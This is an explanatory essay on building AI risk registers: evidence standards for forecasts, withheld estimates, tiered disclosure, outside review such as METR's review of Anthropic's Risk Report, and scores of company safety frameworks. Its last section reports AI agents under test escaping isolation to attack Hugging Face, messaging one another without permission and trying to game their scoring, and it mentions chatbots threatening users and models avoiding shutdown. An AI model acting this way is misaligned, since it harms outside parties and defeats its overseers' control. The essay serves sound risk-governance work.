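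Gates also encourage box-ticking. Palia and colleagues worry about "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing a form rather than for sound reasoning. They want "not assessed", "withheld" and "insufficient evidence" to remain acceptable answers. In a risk register, a gate should block only the number or label attached to a hazard. If it can also block the hazard's entry, the register will lose the dangers that nobody can safely test.

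### How much evidence a policy needs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep the field's most prominent forecasts, the probabilities of human extinction from AI, out of public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of this risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate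 among superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's good track record can't validate these judgments. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first has the better logarithmic score. They conclude that nobody can detect systematic exaggeration of rare risks.

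That conclusion is too strong, because the number depends on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and all the true probabilities were below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. If a forecaster gave 1% to risks of one in a million, those forecasts would look too high after 300 questions without an event. But even a long record on other rare events may not show how accurate a forecaster is about AI, so the argument from missing past cases still holds.

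Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a better reason than a guess, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This burden is especially important because multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives seems to justify almost any measure. They think forecasters can still publish, but want each forecast to come with its method and evidence. They accept forecasts of AI milestones as a guide to policy, but say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an aggregate number.

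Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the industry. A clean record can also mislead. Nine successful launches of the Challenger space shuttle made NASA engineers more willing to neglect warnings before the tenth.

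Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a high standard of evidence, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, while the evidence for AI-caused extinction is mostly missing.

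Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly includes prediction and analysis in evidence-based policy, along with observed harms.

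The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also calls for "evidence-seeking policies" and supports incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The $1 million example helps explain why. A reporting rule costs so little that it is worthwhile at almost any probability either side would consider, whereas stopping AI development would cost so much that the decision depends on the exact probability, which nobody can supply.

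Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Casper and colleagues about who should bear the risk of error when a burdensome restriction is proposed and evidence is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect published forecasts to be too high, partly because of who makes them. Many AI researchers entered the field believing that AI can change the world, and people who already fear an AI catastrophe may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Casper and colleagues expect published research to understate the harm. Both could be right, since one claim is about forecasts and the other is about studies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Their claim about restrictions has no past cases to support it either, so it should meet the standard they set for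 other people's forecasts.

### Publishing the gap and commissioning evidence

One middle course is to publish the hazard, state that its likelihood is unknown, and collect the evidence needed to estimate it. The payment agent's entry does this. It works there because a sample of invoices can provide an estimate within months, the estimate could change the decision, and keeping staff approval in the meantime is a small burden.

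Without a deadline, the same course becomes the delay that Casper and colleagues describe. The entry should name the study, the person responsible, the deadline and what happens if no result arrives by then. In the example, staff keep approving payments until someone produces the estimate, which gives the people who want the agent to work alone a reason to produce it. If someone decides to go ahead without the evidence, Palia and colleagues would want the record to name that person, explain why the uncertainty is tolerable and give the decision an expiry date.

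Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning independent evaluators to studies at random, so that a developer can't pick a friendly one. For gaps that need ongoing data more than a single study, they propose a trusted outside body to collect reports of AI incidents, modelled on the one that receives confidential safety reports in US aviation.

This approach works less well for an entry on human extinction. Researchers could study individual steps, such as whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down, but no study will produce a dependable overall probability of extinction by a given date. The register can list the hazard with a note that this probability is missing. A government can adopt the cheap measures that both sides support, but it will have to decide on the expensive ones without a dependable probability. More research won't remove the disagreement over who should bear the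 risk of error.

### How withholding can flatter a record

Withholding poorly supported forecasts is good practice, but it also removes the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose Farid makes 100 forecasts and publishes only 80, because he honestly considers the evidence for the other 20 too thin.

| | Forecasts | Stated probability | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80 | 5% | 4 | 0.048 |
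| Withheld | 20 | 20% | 12 | 0.40 |
| All | 100 | | 16 | 0.118 |

A forecaster who withholds his forecasts on hard cases can look perfectly calibrated to readers even if he badly underestimated those cases, which may be the ones they most needed help with. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty on the questions he answers but doesn't affect which ones he chooses. A less honest forecaster could do the same on purpose by publishing only forecasts close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who withholds everything has no published errors. Alpay and Alpay treat the error rate of published answers as undefined when a system publishes nothing, and they report it together with the share of answers published.

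Every register should therefore state how many claims it withholds and why. For example:

The team considered 60 claims. It published 31 with a likelihood and 17 marked "likelihood: not assessed", with the reason in each row. It withheld 12: nine because no source supported the hazard, two because the sources concerned a different kind of system, and one because the details could help an attacker.

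Disclosing even just the number of withheld forecasts limits how far a record can mislead. If readers know that Farid withheld 20 forecasts, they can work out that his overall Brier score is at worst 0.238, the score he would have if he had been completely wrong about all 20. They can't set any limit without that count. It is better still for the forecaster to give an auditor a dated copy of the withheld numbers to score later with the rest. Those numbers then count towards the forecaster's record without the public having to see figures that the evidence didn't support.

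The reviewer should then look for patterns in what the owner withheld. If most of the missing likelihoods belong to the most severe risks, the register's average evidence grade will overstate the strength of the evidence on those risks. The owner may also have withheld only the alarming estimates. A statement that AI adds little risk is also a claim about likelihood, and the owner should mark it "not assessed" if its evidence is no better than the evidence behind the withheld estimates.

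## Disclosure, outside review and revision

Readers may be unable to check the claims a register publishes, even if it states how many it withholds. The critic of the AI 2027 timelines model found its faults because the forecasters had put their code online, but few registers give outsiders that much material to check.

### What a stranger needs to repeat the review

Someone who took no part in the work should be able to reproduce its numbers from the published material and see where they would have chosen differently. This requires eight things.

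| Publish | What a stranger can then do |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of each question, with definitions and dates | Notice that people could read it in two ways, as some of the MIT Delphi experts did with the $100 billion threshold |
| Each source, with the passage relied on, the AI model's version and the test date | Check that the passage supports the claim, and count the separate datasets |
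| Every individual estimate, from every round | See a split that the average hides, and look for anchoring and dropout |
| The rule for combining estimates | Try another rule, such as the median instead of the mean |
| Assumptions, formulas and code | Change an input and rerun the model |
| Dissent, in the dissenter's own words | Learn what evidence would change that person's mind |
| Each contributor's employer, funders and stake in the result | Recalculate without one group |
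| Past versions, with a reason for each change | See whether a limit moved after a model had crossed it |

Publishing individual estimates can conflict with disclosing panel members' conflicts of interest. If the report on a nine-member panel lists each estimate beside the forecaster's employer, colleagues can guess who said what, and the next panel will be more guarded. The organiser can publish the estimates under code letters, describe conflicts of interest by group, and leave the key to the codes with an auditor.

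Owners easily lose past versions, because the new file replaces the old one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI may have had a good reason to remove them, but a reader who has only the final version wouldn't know to ask. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies' commitments had also weakened, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a change log.

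### Keeping dangerous details back

Some of this material could help an attacker. A model of a biological attack, for instance, may show which step most people fail at and how they could get past it. Under *tiered disclosure*, the public sees the general structure of a model, and only reviewers with suitable clearance or a legal mandate see the sensitive details. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported this approach and suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply in other settings.

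Withholding one number achieves nothing if everything around it is public. Suppose a published model has four steps and a total probability of 2%. Three of the steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, and the publisher keeps the fourth secret. Anyone can recover it:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5} = 20\%.$$

The publisher would have to withhold a second step too, or give the total only as a broad band.

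Secrecy can also protect weak evidence. A reader who meets the words "details withheld for security reasons" can't tell whether the file holds a careful trial or one engineer's guess. The owner can prevent most of this by publishing everything about the evidence except its dangerous content:

> The evidence for step 3 is one laboratory study, finished in March 2026 and graded "limited". We withhold the method because it could help an attacker. Two reviewers from outside the company have read the full study and agree with the grade.

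Reviewers who can read the redacted material can also assess the redactions. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. Any risk register with a secret part could include a similar statement, signed by someone who has read that part and doesn't work for the register's owner.

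The owner should also give a separate reason for each item withheld. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold a laboratory method but a poor one to withhold a staff questionnaire.

### Who reviews, and with what independence

Internal teams have the most information and get it first, but their employer usually wants to release the product. Many companies don't promise even internal review. Seven of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got 0% for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%.

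Outside evaluators have less at stake in a launch, but they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment. Government institutes may have security clearance and, in some countries, legal powers. They can also come under political pressure. Participants in the workshop wanted a body like the UN's climate panel to combine several independent AI risk models, but they noted that the panel works by consensus, which has allowed governments with an interest in low estimates to put pressure on it. Public critics are independent of the developer and can publish what they like, but they have only public information.

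No single reviewer has both full access and full independence, so it makes sense for a register's owner to use more than one kind and give each the questions it can answer. An internal team can check that the register matches the test logs, while an outsider is better placed to judge whether the tests were the right ones. Readers need to know who chose each reviewer, who paid them, who set the scope, and who could have stopped publication.

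Jackson and colleagues report that an organisation which provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit it. They point to *independent verification and validation*, the established practice of having a separate body check the work. One reason for the rule is financial, since an auditor that finds fault with a model it built exposes its own mistake. The rule would make sense even if everyone were honest, because someone who assumed that the steps of the hospital attack were independent will check the multiplication and get the same answer. Only someone who never made that assumption will question it. The workshop therefore discussed a division of labour in which developers produce the first risk model and outsiders validate, challenge or extend it with their own information.

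The rule is hard to follow in a small field. Stelling and colleagues wrote their assessment at SaferAI, which also develops risk-modelling methods and helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third of twelve. The scoring criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the scorers. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who doubts G42's result can rescore it in an afternoon. That makes the conflict of interest tolerable, but they could easily have asked someone from another organisation to score G42's framework.

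### What laws and company policies require

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it should mean. Without a list to check a company's method against, a reviewer can ask which methods the company considered and why it rejected the others. The Code, as published in July 2025, also calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

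California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague commitments, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing. Stelling and colleagues scored such discretionary wording lower than firm commitments because outsiders can't check it.

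They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18% and the highest score 34%, for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%. On the matters that concern a reviewer of risk models, they found:

- *Risk modelling.* Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, with the other ten between 4% and 29%. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risk models.
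- *Justification.* Companies typically promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Google DeepMind scored 50% for arguing that such pairings keep the remaining risk acceptable, while half the companies scored 10% or less.
- *Outside audit.* G42 scored 90% for promising yearly audits. Anthropic scored 75%, but it limited its audits to whether it had followed its procedures. An audit of that kind can find that a risk report came out late, but not that its conclusion is wrong.
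- *Non-interference.* All twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without suppression.

The scores rate written frameworks, so a company with good practices but a thin framework will score badly, and one that makes strong commitments but ignores them will score well. They also cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

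Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk for each threat based on what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm, and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic describes outside review of the reports as an aim. For models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, its plans are firmer and include review by at least one "disinterested" outsider. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested a review by the time the second Risk Report appeared in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article lists outside review and a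 redacted incident among the things that would settle its remaining questions.

### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

METR published an outside review of one part of Anthropic's first Risk Report. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

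METR saw the questionnaire, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and summaries of follow-up conversations with staff. It disputed several things.

The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who believed the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who believed it was 0.1%, so the survey couldn't support a conclusion of "very low", whatever the sixteen people answered. METR recommends adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

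Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. It also disliked the selective follow-up, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even friendly conversations would bias the results, because nobody went back to staff who might have misread the question and given a reassuring answer. The questionnaire's wording also favored reassuring answers, with a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

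METR's remaining two objections are to Anthropic's argument. First, AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that it would come first, though METR thinks it probably would.

METR gave separate verdicts on the report's information, reasoning and conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. METR based its agreement on its own testing and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A register that records only METR's agreement omits its finding that the report's evidence was inadequate.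 Because part of the deciding evidence came from METR itself, someone else should check that part.

METR (2026) published two versions of the review and recommends the original. The second allows for a correction that Anthropic was expected to make to its account of the survey, so it drops two objections. Readers can compare the two versions to see that the review changed the description of one survey answer.

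Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact METR's review, and it could also veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to leave out the veto. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know how many other reviews were blocked. In this case Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had come out. METR's four-company study had better terms. According to its announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

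METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

### The UK National Risk Register

Governments kept registers of rare disasters long before AI companies did. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which makes it an example of tiered disclosure. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, then rate the likelihood and impact of that scenario.

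A risk register can rank a risk correctly and still mislead the people who use it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms spread, and the preparations hadn't allowed for that. The likelihood score had been defensible, but an official review criticised how much had come to depend on one scenario. It recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another.

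The government now supplements the ranking with a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether the state could respond. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and the government had a red team (people assigned to attack a plan or system) challenge it for the first time.

AI fits badly into the older part of the system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, and it treats AI as a slow pressure on other risks rather than as a possible emergency. If the LEAP experts' forecast is right, the likelihood rule shouldn't exclude AI. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity by 2030 is 0.3%, which works out at more than 1 in 2,000 a year, over fifty times the threshold. The two-year limit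 could still exclude it. Rules like these should be published with the register, because readers tend to assume that a missing risk is a small one.

Mengesha and colleagues would ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers today, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would use to shut the computers down. Their pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none more than twice, so its rankings are only illustrative. The questions are still a good addition to any entry marked "likelihood: not assessed", because the entry's owner can answer them now without estimating a likelihood.

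### Assumptions, triggers and dates

A risk estimate can go out of date while every word of the entry stays the same. To catch this, Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each number in a model, with the evidence for each one and how confident the modellers are in it. For the company whose AI agent pays invoices, part of the log might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Recheck when | Last checked |
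|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every payment | System settings; high | Anyone changes the approval rule | 1 October 2026 |
| Staff stop most wrong payments | Five of six in the June test; low | Each person has to check a quarter more payments | 1 October 2026 |
| The agent is the version tested in June | Supplier's release notes; high | The supplier updates the model | 1 October 2026 |
| Criminals use tricks like the testers' | Testers' judgment; low | Another company reports a new kind of attack | 3 August 2026 |

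The third column lists *triggers*, events that require the owner to review an entry again. Most workshop participants preferred them to a fixed timetable, which is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when they don't. Their examples were the release of a much more capable model, a documented new type of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption. Because people can miss a trigger, the owner also needs the last-checked date to see which entries are overdue for review, and might decide to check every entry at least once every six months. The date of the last change can't serve this purpose, because an entry that somebody examined last week and left alone can have the same date as one that nobody has opened in two years.

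Long documents also need a cut-off date for evidence. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

When a grade changes, the owner should say what kind of change it was. The August report had several kinds. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The grade for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed that its protective filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A change like that means an earlier grade was too favourable, so the owner should mark the old version as wrong instead of letting readers think the danger has only just grown.

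Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. In its version history, Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat of concern better, and the new wording may well do so. But a reader who sees only "threshold not met" won't know that the same finding might have met the old one. After changing a definition, an owner should report the result under both wordings at least once.

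The version history is otherwise a good model for a register. It gives a dated reason for each change and links to marked-up comparisons for the smaller recent ones, though not for the complete rewrite in February 2026. It also records that in 2024 Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days, then extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. Because Anthropic disclosed this, critics can debate whether the reason was a good one.

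### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a brief independent investigation published that August, METR found that the agents had exchanged messages, though they should have had no contact with one another, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

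An event like this sets off triggers all over a register, and an owner in a hurry may raise every score that mentions AI agents. It is better to ask which claim in each entry the event bears on. For another developer's register, the answers might be:

| Entry | What should move | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test attack outside systems | The hazard now has a documented case | Likelihood, until someone counts comparable tests |
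| Isolated test environments contain agents (a treatment) | Confidence falls, and the owner retests | The verdict on this developer's own environment, until the retest |
| Agents cooperate without permission | The hazard now has a documented case | Any claim about how often this happens in ordinary office work |
| Agents game the way they are scored | Evidence improves, because this happened outside an artificial exercise | Claims that agents resist being shut down |
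| Criminals use AI agents to break into companies | Evidence of the capability improves | Likelihood, which also depends on criminals' access and intentions |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | Nothing automatically | The probability, unless the owner had said in advance how such an event would change it |

The likelihoods do not change because the number of comparable tests is unknown. If developers had run 50, one escape would suggest a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%. If they had run 5,000, it would suggest 0.02%. Hundreds of agents took part, but they were in contact with one another, so they count as one escape. If a register cites several accounts of the attack, those also count as one case.

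The treatment row is the most urgent. A developer that relies on similar isolation has reason to check its own test environment even without a failure rate, because the check takes little effort and the isolation was meant to prevent exactly the kind of failure documented. Until the retest is done, the entry should list the treatment as "unconfirmed since July 2026", and any likelihood estimate that depends on the treatment working should carry the same label.
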